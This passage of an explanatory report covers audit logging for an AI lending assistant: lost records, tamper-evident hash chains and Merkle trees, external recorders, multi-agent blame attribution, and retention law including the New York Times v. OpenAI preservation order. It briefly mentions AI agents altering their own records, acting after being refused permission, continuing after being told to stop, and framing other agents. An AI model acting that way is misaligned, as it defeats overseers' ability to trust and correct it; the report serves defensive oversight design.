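A crash at the lender's peak can therefore destroy about 145 spans. OpenTelemetry's *Logs SDK* specifies a default delay of one second for the toolkit's separate log-record channel, which would reduce the loss to about 29. A normal shutdown sends whatever is waiting, but a crash leaves no time for that. The batching software also receives only finished spans, so if a model call crashes the program, the span for that call never enters the queue.

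A log server outage causes a different loss. The assistant keeps working while its spans pile up in a queue, which would fill in about 71 seconds at peak or nearly 12 minutes at the average rate. Once the queue is full, the software drops new spans. In a ten-minute outage at peak, the assistant would produce 17,400 spans, and the queue could save at most 2,048.

Losses can also start before the queue fills. If the log server accepts a connection but never replies, the software cancels the attempt after 30 seconds by default. The software must drop a batch that fails to send, and OpenTelemetry leaves any retries to the component that sends it. The lender should check how that component behaves before relying on the 71 seconds.

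Later stages can add more delay. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance*, a guide for a search system that often stores such data, recommends a three-second delay for its processing pipeline at volumes like the lender's. The delay allows larger batches, which make indexing more efficient. If that stage also holds its batch only in memory, a crash there could destroy another 87 records.

The lender can avoid most of this by flushing each record to a local disk before sending it to the log server. Ten minutes of records at peak take up about 140 megabytes, and a whole day takes 2 gigabytes. The log server could then be down all weekend without any records being lost, as long as the local disk has room and doesn't fail.

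### Sampling

Companies with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their records, plausibly 1%. If the lender kept each record independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of keeping all five for one application would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. With 50,000 applications a day, it could expect to keep a complete set less than once every 500 years.

Sampling whole applications at 1% would give the lender 500 complete cases a day. OpenTelemetry supports this because it can apply the sampling decision for a task's first step to every later step. The default in OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* works this way and keeps everything. Sampling whole applications works only if the lender treats each application as a single task. If a case pauses overnight for a missing document and resumes as a new task, the software makes a new decision, and the lender may keep only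 part of the case.

Even when whole-case sampling works, there is a 99% chance the lender didn't keep the woman's case. OpenTelemetry lets a company set rules by type of task, so the lender could record every loan decision in full and sample only routine traffic, such as automated checks that a server is running.

### Stopping or continuing without records

Sooner or later the lender won't be able to write records, perhaps because a disk is full or the second machine has failed. It then has to either stop the assistant or let it continue without a record. Designers disagree about which to do. RuntimeGuard-AI stops when a write fails, but Arslan cites a rival design, NovaFabric, whose developers insist that recording "must never stall or fail the agent".

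Whether a system should stop when it can't write evidence is, according to Xu, a policy decision that the software should make explicit. When he made evidence writes fail, the full version of his software left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it wouldn't mark them as complete without evidence. This kept the log accurate, but it couldn't prevent the actions, because the software wrote this evidence after sending them. A system meant to stop when it can't write evidence has to check that it can write before it acts.

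The sensible choice depends on how much harm an unrecorded mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | If records can't be written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer when a branch opens | Slight | Yes | Continue and count the unrecorded answers |
| Sending a routine payment reminder | Slight | No | Send it later |
| Refusing a loan | Serious | Only if they can find the case | Hold the letter until the record is safe |
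| Paying out a loan | Serious | Often not | Stop before the payment |

A lender can reverse a wrong loan refusal by approving the application later, but it needs records to know which refusals were wrong. Waiting does little harm by comparison, since a ten-minute outage at peak would delay about 3,480 applications by about ten minutes.

In other settings, stopping can be dangerous. A self-driving car on a motorway has to keep driving even if its log is full. Ventilators and systems that cool chemical reactors have to keep running too. If a bank's assistant for blocking stolen cards shut down, thieves could spend freely until it was back on. Such systems should continue, save a minimal record in separate memory if they can, and alert a person. They can also finish a task already under way but not start another until someone has repaired the log. The car, for example, could complete its journey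 or pull over safely, then stay parked until the repair is done.

Attackers can exploit either policy. By filling the log disk, they can act unobserved if the assistant continues without records, or shut down the lender's business if it stops. A second place to store records, which the first system can't fill, makes both attacks harder. The lender should decide all this in advance and record who approved it, because an engineer on duty during a failure will probably just get the service running again.

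### Noticing that records are missing

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expects deployers' monitoring to include alerts on audit data. An alert triggered by suspicious records can't fire when no records arrive, so the lender also needs alerts that fire when records stop arriving.

At the average rate, 29 records should arrive every ten seconds, so even a short gap during the day means something is broken. At night the lender can send a test record every minute and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive. It should also monitor the queue, which at peak is half full after 35 seconds, and count every dropped record and failed batch. These alerts must not go through the log server, because an outage there would block them too.

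Small, steady losses are harder to see. If the lender lost 1% of its records, ordinary changes in traffic would hide the loss, which would average fewer than two records a minute. Comparing the log with an independent count every night would reveal it. The provider's bill may show how many model calls the lender made, and the mail system records how many letters it sent. If the provider counted 251,300 calls and the log has 248,800 records, 2,500 are missing, and the lender can use the sequence numbers or application numbers to find out which.

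Records can also arrive with parts missing. By default, OpenTelemetry lets a program discard any events beyond 128 in a single span. A long agent run stored as one span could lose its later steps, and the software would print at most one warning. The lender should treat that warning as a sign that evidence was lost, or store each step as its own span.

### Recorders outside the system

All of these protections are weaker if the assistant writes its own records, because the fault that makes it misbehave may also stop it from recording. Aviation addressed this problem long ago with the flight data recorder, which collects readings from an airliner's systems without controlling any of them. The aircraft can still fly if the recorder fails, and the recorder's armoured case, usually near the tail, gives it a good chance of surviving a crash. Cars have a weaker version, an event data recorder that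 saves data from a short period around a crash but often shares a unit with the airbag controls. Missing crash data has already become an issue in court.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log of agents' actions that makes later changes detectable. The paper explicitly does not guarantee a complete record, since the system protects the events it receives but doesn't ensure that every event reaches it. The system therefore provides only part of what an investigator would expect from a flight recorder.

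Arslan's system shows how the recorder's position matters. In one arrangement, the agent's software asks for permission and then carries out the action itself. An agent that was refused permission to make a payment could still make it, and the log would contain only the refusal. In the other arrangement, a separate program sits between the agent and its tools and holds each action until the decision is recorded. The agent can't skip this step unless it has another way to reach the tools.

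The lender could route every model call and every letter through a separate machine that records each one before passing it on. Only that machine should have the passwords for the provider and the mail system, so the assistant can't bypass it. The machine would have recorded the request for application 31-7720 even if the assistant had crashed a moment later. It wouldn't record steps that happen entirely inside the assistant, such as a filter check, so the assistant would still have to report those itself. Because all traffic passes through this machine, its failure would stop every application, so the lender has good reason to keep a spare running.

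## Making altered or deleted records detectable

By June, the lender has stored the record of the March refusal for three months, and several people have had the chance to change it. An intruder might want to erase traces of the break-in. An employee who linked the wrong payslip might want to swap two digits, changing 31-7720 to 31-7702. The lender has a motive to alter the record once the woman hires a lawyer. Software with write access can also damage the record. A clean-up script may be faulty, and AI agents have altered some of their own records.

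These cases need different defences. A password will stop most employees from altering a log, but it won't stop a lender from rewriting its own.

### Separate storage

The simplest defence is to keep the log on another machine and give the assistant's account permission to add records but not to read, change or delete them. An intruder who steals the assistant's password can still add false records but can't change or delete existing ones.

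The log machine's administrator can still alter or delete records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, therefore recommends keeping two copies of the log. The lender's engineers would run a searchable copy, and a compliance team or outside auditor would run one that only accepts additions. Comparing the copies every hour or day would reveal a change to either, unless both parties colluded.

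Records are also vulnerable to tampering before they reach the log machine. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a computer with a fast and reliable connection can send each record away as it writes it. This is normally easy, since the lender's peak of 29 records a second is only about 230 kilobytes a second. But if the log machine is down all weekend, the records wait on a local disk, where an intruder has two days to edit them.

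Schneier and Kelsey also say that no cryptographic method can prevent log entries from being deleted. Cryptography can only reveal tampering. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't overwrite what it has recorded, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

### Chaining each record to the one before

In a *hash chain*, every record includes the hash of the previous record. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

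| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched payslip from application 31-7720 | none | a41c |
| 2 | Refused: income below threshold | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Sent refusal letter | 7be2 | d903 |

If an employee changes the number in record 1 to 31-7702, the record's hash changes too, say to 58f0. Record 2 still contains the original hash, a41c, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The employee could put 58f0 into record 2, but that changes record 2's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in record 3.

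Like sequence numbers, the chain doesn't reveal when the latest records have been removed. If record 3 is deleted, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the letter appears never to have been sent.

A hash chain also does not expose a complete rewrite. Someone who controls the whole log can edit record 1 and recalculate everything after it, because computing a hash requires no secret. According to Sharif's draft, recalculation takes about 0.11 milliseconds for a typical record. The lender's records are larger, but even if each took ten times as long, rebuilding a full day's chain would take less than five minutes.

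Both tricks fail if someone else has a copy of the last hash, d903, because the shortened log ends in 7be2 and the rewritten log ends in a new value.

### Keys that change after every record

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects old records even when nobody else has a copy of the latest hash. It uses a *message authentication code*, a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the key never changed, an intruder who found it could forge the whole log, so the method changes the key after every record.

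The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same key. The logging machine tags each record with the current key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. A hash can't be run backwards, so key 500 leads to key 501 but not to key 499. An intruder who breaks in after record 499 finds only key 500. He can delete earlier records, but he can't forge valid tags for replacements or for a closing entry that would make the log appear to end earlier. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the others and find the first record whose tag doesn't match.

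Each record is also encrypted with a key derived from its tagging key, so the intruder can't read the applications the lender logged before the break-in. The trusted machine can give an auditor the keys to some records and not others.

Records written after the break-in get no protection, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. The trusted machine discovers deletions only when it next receives the log. Anyone with the first key can compute all the later ones, so if the lender's head office holds that key, the method protects the log against intruders but not against the lender.

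Storing old tags in readable form can undo this protection in systems that save space by keeping one running tag for the whole log. An intruder can delete the latest records and replace the current tag with an old one, and the shortened log will still pass the check. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) identifies this weakness in an earlier system called KennyLoggings. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the tags it stores.

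### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a hash chain means working through all the records between it and a hash the auditor trusts. A *Merkle tree* shortens this by hashing the records in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, the *root*. With four records it looks like this:

```
                root = hash(h12, h34)
               /                     \
     h12 = hash(h1, h2)       h34 = hash(h3, h4)
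        /         \              /         \
      h1           h2          h3           h4
      |            |           |            |
  record 1     record 2    record 3     record 4
```

Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains this with a similar tree.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a record belongs to the tree behind a given root. For record 3, the lender gives the auditor the record along with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the root, record 3 is in the tree and nobody has changed it since the lender computed the root.

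A proof for one of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The lender's 250,000 daily records fit into a tree with 18 levels of pairing, because 2¹⁸ is 262,144. A proof for the woman's record therefore needs 18 hashes of 32 bytes, or 576 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while the paper's tree needed 3 kilobytes.

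The woman could check such a proof without seeing anyone else's application, since she receives only hashes. But if the neighbouring record is short and predictable, she could hash likely contents until one matched. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. Suppose an auditor has the root of the four records above, and the lender adds records 5 and 6. The new root is the hash of the old root and h56, the hash covering the two new records. The lender sends h56, and the auditor checks that it combines with the old root to give the new one. If the lender had altered record 2, no value it could send would pass this check. When the old tree isn't a complete branch of the new one, the proof needs a few more hashes but works the same way.

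Certificate Transparency, specified in RFC 9162, uses both kinds of proof on a large scale. It is a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and it lets a site's owner discover certificates issued without permission. Outsiders don't have to trust the companies that run the logs, because they can check the logs themselves.

In a description of such logs, Google distinguishes checks that any client can do from full audits, which require the entire dataset. It expects a few dedicated auditors to do the full audits. The woman can check her own record as a client, but counting how many refusals went out without review would take a full audit.

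### Why somebody outside has to keep the root

A dishonest lender could keep two trees for 12 March. In March it gives the woman the root of one tree and a proof that her refusal is in the log. In June it shows the regulator the other tree, which has a different root and omits her application. Every proof in both trees is valid, so the woman and the regulator can discover the deception only by comparing their roots for that day.

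If the lender signed both roots, its signatures are strong evidence against it, because an honest log has only one root for a given set of records.

Crosby and Wallach's design addresses this problem by requiring clients to pass each signed root to auditors as soon as they receive it. At least one auditor must check each root, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. A log operator that knows nobody will check a root can tamper with the records it covers without being detected. Loan applicants won't exchange hashes with each other, so the lender would do better to send each root to a *witness*, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service, or to publish it where everyone sees the same value. A root is 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the applicants.

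Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI prototype groups records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the previous one. He says that without a witness, its operator could still keep two versions of the log, leave out records before building a tree, or restore an older copy of the whole log. A receipt code on the woman's letter would help detect the last two.

If the lender sends one root each night, it has up to a day to rewrite a record unnoticed. Beshane's prototype took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 records, so a full day of the lender's records would take roughly a quarter of a second. The lender could therefore send a root every minute, and at most about 1,740 records could then be altered unnoticed at peak.

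If the lender deletes the woman's record, the witness's root exposes the deletion but can't bring the record back.

### What the protection costs

Making altered or deleted records detectable takes very little computing for the lender. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. An auditor using Beshane's software needs about 4 microseconds to check an inclusion proof.

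Operating system logs are much harder to protect. They record each request a program makes to the system, such as opening a file, and programs on a busy server make an enormous number of requests. The lender would want such a log too, because it could show who had opened the file containing the March records.

An intruder's first steps leave entries in the system's log a brief time before he gains full control and can erase them. Nitro therefore uses a secret key to tag each entry immediately, inside the operating system's kernel, and then changes the key. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. Nitro needs about 1.2 kilobytes of secret data on a 36-core machine, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings, so an attacker has less to steal.

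Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy stress and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary use. They also measured how many entries each system lost in seven stress tests.

| System | Tamper protection | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Built in from the start | 0% | 2.17% |
| eAudit | None | 0% | 4.94% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Added afterwards | 9.75% | 52.11% |
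| QuickLog2 | Added to an older logger | 30.92% | 98.03% |

The losses matter more than the speed, because a system that drops 98% of its entries under load is of little use to an investigator, however well it protects the rest. Losses can also be mistaken for tampering. If an entry disappears after the system has included it in the running tag, the final check fails, and the auditor can't tell from the tag whether an intruder deleted it or a full buffer dropped it. These tests pushed the machines far harder than a loan business would, and Nitro's developers ran them, so the gap may be different in practice. But the eAudit results are a good reason to plan the protection and the logging together.

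A variant called Nitro-R cuts the overhead by a further 34% on average by discarding duplicate entries before it tags them. In the tests, an entry counted as a duplicate if the same event recurred within a second. The lender should be wary of discarding duplicates from its own records, since two identical entries might mean that the assistant sent a letter twice.

### Several agents with separate keys

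Suppose the lender replaces its assistant with three agents from different suppliers. One fetches documents, another decides, and the third sends letters. After a wrongful refusal, each supplier has a reason to blame the others, and they can't settle the dispute with a log that any of them could have edited.

In Du and Chen's Audita, each agent signs its messages with its own key and cites the messages it acts on. The deciding agent's refusal would cite the message that delivered the payslip, which would cite the request for it. Recipients acknowledge each message, and at regular intervals the system seals the messages in a Merkle tree and gives the root to all parties. If someone later deletes a message, its hash remains in the sealed tree and in the messages that cite it, so the record still shows that a message is missing and which agent sent it.

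Audita then uses the verified messages to work out who caused the harm. It first discards instructions whose effects never reached the outcome, then replays the incident without each remaining instruction. An agent whose message was the only cause gets a responsibility score of 1. If either of two agents' messages would have caused the harm alone, each agent gets ½. Audita separately checks whether the agent broke a rule that applied to it.

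Du and Chen tested the protection by forging messages in both a signed record and an unsigned copy. The forgeries didn't change Audita's verdict on the signed record, but they shifted the blame to an innocent agent in all 450 tests on the unsigned copy. Deletions made the scores less precise, but the reported range always contained the true value.

A dishonest agent with a valid key can also make an innocent agent a real cause of harm. For example, it could follow the rule "cause harm only if a message from agent B arrives". This tactic made B a cause in all 600 simulated incidents, but Audita never found B at fault because B had followed its own rules.

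The guarantees hold only if the components can be replayed exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. Most hosted models can't be replayed exactly, and two agents that share a folder can influence each other outside the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could no longer detect part of the responsibility, but it didn't assign that part to anyone else. Messages are also unprotected until they are sealed in a tree.

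Storage is not an obstacle. Each signed message adds 393 bytes, so 250,000 messages a day would add 98 megabytes, about 5% of the lender's current volume. The evidence is a bigger concern because it comes from agents solving school mathematics problems and from a simulated robot facility, not from companies with money at stake.

### The proposed internet standard

A common format would make all this easier for suppliers. Sharif's draft proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft chains records with hashes and makes signatures and outside timestamps optional. For high-risk systems, it requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. At higher trust levels, it recommends that a component other than the agent write the records.

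The draft has no official standing. The IETF's page for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission that no part of the organisation has adopted. The second version appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless an update replaces it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a meeting to form a working group on auditing agents across organisations, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. A separate draft architecture on the IETF's site has the same aim. In a rival IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, the log's operator signs the records instead of the agent, and a later version is meant to define the witness's role.

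Sharif's text also needs two corrections. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty, although the EU had already postponed it, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycles when it covers logging.

A more serious weakness is that each session has its own chain. If the lender treated each application as a session, somebody could delete the woman's entire session and leave the other 49,999 chains that day intact. Removing only the end of a session would look like a crash, and the draft lets monitoring software add a substitute closing record after a crash. The draft advises storing a hash of each finished session in a separate system. The lender should treat that advice as compulsory and also send the witness the number of sessions.

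### Records that were wrong from the start

None of these methods can establish that a record was true or complete when the system wrote it. Beshane's prototype doesn't verify the model name, user or time that other software supplies; it only makes later changes to those values detectable. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage, which their tree would preserve like any other record. If an event was never logged, it has no hash, and there is no gap in the log to reveal the omission.

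Suppose the lender's document tool had logged the application number it was meant to use, 31-7702, instead of the one it actually used. The lender would have sealed that record within a minute, and the witness would have held the root since March. In June every proof would check out, and the investigator would conclude that the assistant had read the woman's own payslip. To find the mistake, somebody would have to open the scan and notice that it had someone else's name on it.

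## How long to keep records, and what privacy law allows

Somebody can open that scan in June only if the lender still has it. But the scan is a stranger's payslip, showing a name, an employer and a salary, and as long as the lender keeps it, someone could steal it or a court could order the lender to hand it over. Deleting it early is also risky, because harm from a loan decision can take years to surface. The woman complained after three months, but if the same fault had led the lender to approve a man for a loan he couldn't afford, he might notice nothing until he missed a payment in the fourth year.

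Storage cost is seldom the main factor in how long to keep records. At 2 gigabytes a day, the lender's records take up 366 gigabytes after six months (183 days) and 7.3 terabytes after ten years. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, ten years of records cost about $146 a month. Scans, at half a megabyte for each application, would add 91 terabytes over ten years, or roughly $1,800 a month, which a lender of this size can afford. The number of people exposed grows at the same rate as the storage, with records covering 9.15 million applications after six months and 182.5 million after ten years.

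### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs described in Article 12 that they control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank may have to keep them longer. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027.

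Six months would have been enough for the woman's complaint in June, because the lender would have had to keep the March record until September. If she had complained in October, the lender could lawfully have deleted the record by then. American lenders have a longer minimum. Regulation B, a federal lending rule, generally requires them to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after they tell the applicant the decision. That is still shorter than the five years an applicant has to sue for discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

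Article 18 of the AI Act sets a much longer period for documents about the system itself. Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation and the EU declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Little of this material concerns individual applicants, so privacy is a weak reason to delete it. In the third year, though, a regulator might find documents on how the lender had designed the assistant to check payslips but nothing about the woman's case.

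The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets no fixed retention period. Its storage-limitation rule lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The lender therefore has to choose a period and justify it. The possibility that someone may complain one day is too broad a justification, because it would allow the lender to keep everything forever. People can also demand that the lender erase their data, for instance when it no longer needs them. The lender can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

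Two people's interests can conflict under these rules. If the stranger asks the lender in July to erase his payslip, the lender can keep it while the woman's claim depends on it, but can't use her claim as a reason to keep the rest of his file. If the woman needs data for a legal claim, she has the right to insist that the lender keep them even when it no longer needs them.

### What the model providers keep

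A lender that asks its model provider for a missing record will usually be too late. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. But its Responses interface keeps response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and its Conversations interface keeps data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar default for its API, with deletion within 30 days unless the law, its usage policy or an agreement with the customer requires something else. Under either default, the provider would have deleted its ordinary copy of the March call by mid-April.

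Some customers sign *zero data retention* contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. These contracts have a few exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows data to be kept to meet legal duties and combat misuse. Some features can also store data despite the contract. For example, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them.

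The strongest models have come with stricter retention terms. In June 2026 Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention for what it calls covered models, with no zero-retention option on any platform where customers could use them. AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data with Anthropic. Anthropic has since announced an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, which it planned to introduce in phases from fall 2026.

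Providers want to keep conversation history for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across several requests, for example when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or an agent carries on after a user has told it to stop. OpenAI's answer is automated monitoring of stored conversations that its staff can't read. The customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys, and OpenAI receives only a signal of the type of activity. Customers still have to trust the monitoring software, because it has to read the text. Privacy protections can also slow repairs, as they did when Anthropic's engineers were diagnosing the faults of 2025.

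Under a zero-retention contract, the lender can still keep its own log, but the provider keeps no copy. If the two later disagree about what the model produced, nobody can check the lender's log against a second record.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can quickly override a deletion policy, as a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft has shown. The New York Times sued the companies in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined later. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because they could contain examples of the chatbot reproducing their work, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

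In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted, but by May the company hadn't indicated it would do so voluntarily. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. The order applied only from then on, so it couldn't restore chats already deleted.

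The order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero-retention contracts, according to Lightcap's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and there was nothing to preserve for zero-retention customers. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, objected that indefinite retention broke the company's promises to its users. OpenAI also warned, The Decoder reports, that keeping deleted chats for longer created new risks of a data breach. The company stored the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

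District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for some users, but the order also covered everyone who had deleted a chat about an illness or a divorce.

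The two sides then agreed to end the general preservation duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed.

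### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the logs. They first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI compresses old chats and stores them offline, where it can search them only by a few details, such as the date. It estimated that preparing the 20 million would take about twelve weeks.

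In October 2025 OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant chats. OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their content, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats out of 20 million. It proposed using search terms and text matching to find them. It also argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers doesn't make a chat harmless, because what the user wrote about their finances or immigration status remains.

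The judges ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, Lee (2026) explains that even chats without newspaper text were relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, relying on three safeguards: the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties may use the material. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones had been tapped. OpenAI was right that the chats remained private, but the court required only enough restrictions on who could read them and why, not anonymity.

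The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in their court papers, report that OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. That is more than a thousand for each log, and Wang called the sample "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

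In July the publishers asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace over a million conversations in the sample, about 5%, because the originals were gone. They also allege that OpenAI already held 78 million conversations in searchable form while telling the court that such searches would need a costly new system. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August it denied violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

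Whoever is right about the deletions, the lender would be in a weak position if a judge ordered it to stop its deletion software and it didn't yet know how. An archive that takes twelve weeks to open is also of little use to someone who has been refused a loan.

### A narrower hold and a deletion schedule

A *legal hold* suspends deletion of records that may be relevant to a dispute. In practice, the deletion software checks a list of held records before each run, and the list shows who imposed each hold, why, and when somebody will review it.

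The lender can keep its holds far narrower than the ChatGPT order if its records have the right fields. When the woman complains, it holds application 31-7702, that day's configuration files and payslip D-5518, which belongs to the stranger's application. It can then search for every other call where the application number in the document request doesn't match the case number. It puts those cases on hold too, and deletes the records of the millions of unaffected applicants on their normal dates.

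Different parts of a record can also have different deletion dates. The schedule below is one possibility for the lender, but local law might require other periods.

| Material | Who can read it | When the lender deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs, outputs and scans | A few investigators, who must log a reason for each visit | Two years after a refusal, or two years after an approved loan ends |
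| Thin records with times, pseudonyms, versions, hashes and decisions | Auditors and engineers | Five years after the full text |
| Instructions, manifests and approvals | Auditors and engineers | Ten years after the lender last used them |
| Published daily roots | Anyone | Never |

Records of approved loans need to be kept longer because the harm may appear only when the borrower can't repay. After the full text is deleted, the thin record can still show that the system was using version 47 of its instructions when it refused somebody on 12 March, and that nobody reviewed the letter, but it can't show what was on the payslip.

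The *pseudonyms* in the thin records are codes that replace names and identity numbers, and they are easy to make badly. Suppose the lender replaces each nine-digit identity number with its hash. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so a thief can hash them all. At ten million hashes a second, this takes 100 seconds, and a modern graphics card is far faster. The hashes fit in 32 gigabytes, at 32 bytes each, so the thief can save them and use them to look up every applicant.

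Adding a random value to each number before hashing makes that shared table useless. But the random value is usually stored next to the hash, and then the thief can still identify any one applicant in another 100 seconds. A *keyed hash* works better because nobody can calculate it without a secret key, which the lender keeps on a different machine. The same applicant always gets the same code, so auditors can still count repeat applications.

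Keyed hashes don't make the data anonymous either. The lender has the key and can link each code to a person, so the GDPR still applies to the data. Other details in a record can also identify someone. Many people have an income of 1,140, but a record that also includes a small town, a rare job and the date of a divorce may fit only one person.

### Destroying a key instead of a record

Erasure conflicts with the protections against tampering, because deleting a record breaks the hash chain. The lender may also be unable to delete the record if the log is on storage that nobody can overwrite, or if an outside auditor has a copy.

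Encryption offers a way around this. When an application arrives, the lender's software creates a random key for that applicant and uses it to encrypt the text and scans before writing them to the log. It stores the key separately, where it can be deleted. To erase the applicant's data, the lender destroys the key. The encrypted record stays in the log, in the backups and with the auditor, but nobody can read it any more. Each key is 32 bytes, so the keys for ten years of applicants take up less than 6 gigabytes.

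The software should encrypt each record first and then calculate its hash from the encrypted text, so that the chain and the Merkle proofs can still be checked after the key is deleted. If it hashed the readable text instead, someone could still test guesses against the hash after the key was deleted, just as with the identity numbers.

With this method, erasure depends on how the lender backs up its keys. If it keeps backups for a year, it can't complete an erasure for a year, but if it keeps none, one failed disk makes every applicant's records unreadable. Backups that expire after two or three weeks are a reasonable compromise, since the GDPR normally gives the lender one month to act on a request. Destroying a key also doesn't remove readable copies elsewhere, such as in a search index, in a spreadsheet on a manager's laptop or in the provider's 30-day log.

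The woman's case is harder because the scan of the payslip is encrypted under the stranger's key, while the text the assistant extracted from it is in her record and encrypted under hers. If the lender destroys the stranger's key without checking for holds, she loses the scan that proves whose payslip it was. If it destroys the key after her claim has ended, his income is still readable in her record. The lender therefore needs to track which records contain copies of each document's contents, and remove or re-encrypt those copies.

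The GDPR doesn't mention key destruction, so a lender can't assume that a regulator will accept it as erasure. Somebody may also find a weakness in the encryption years later. Where the storage allows it, the lender should delete the encrypted text as well as the key.

### Evidence or surveillance

Rare faults are a strong reason to keep records longer. A fault that affects one application in a million would occur at the lender about once every 20 days. Six months of logs would contain nine cases and ten years would contain 182, and an investigator may need more than nine to find what they have in common. Short retention also helps whoever caused the harm, because they only have to wait for the records to be deleted.

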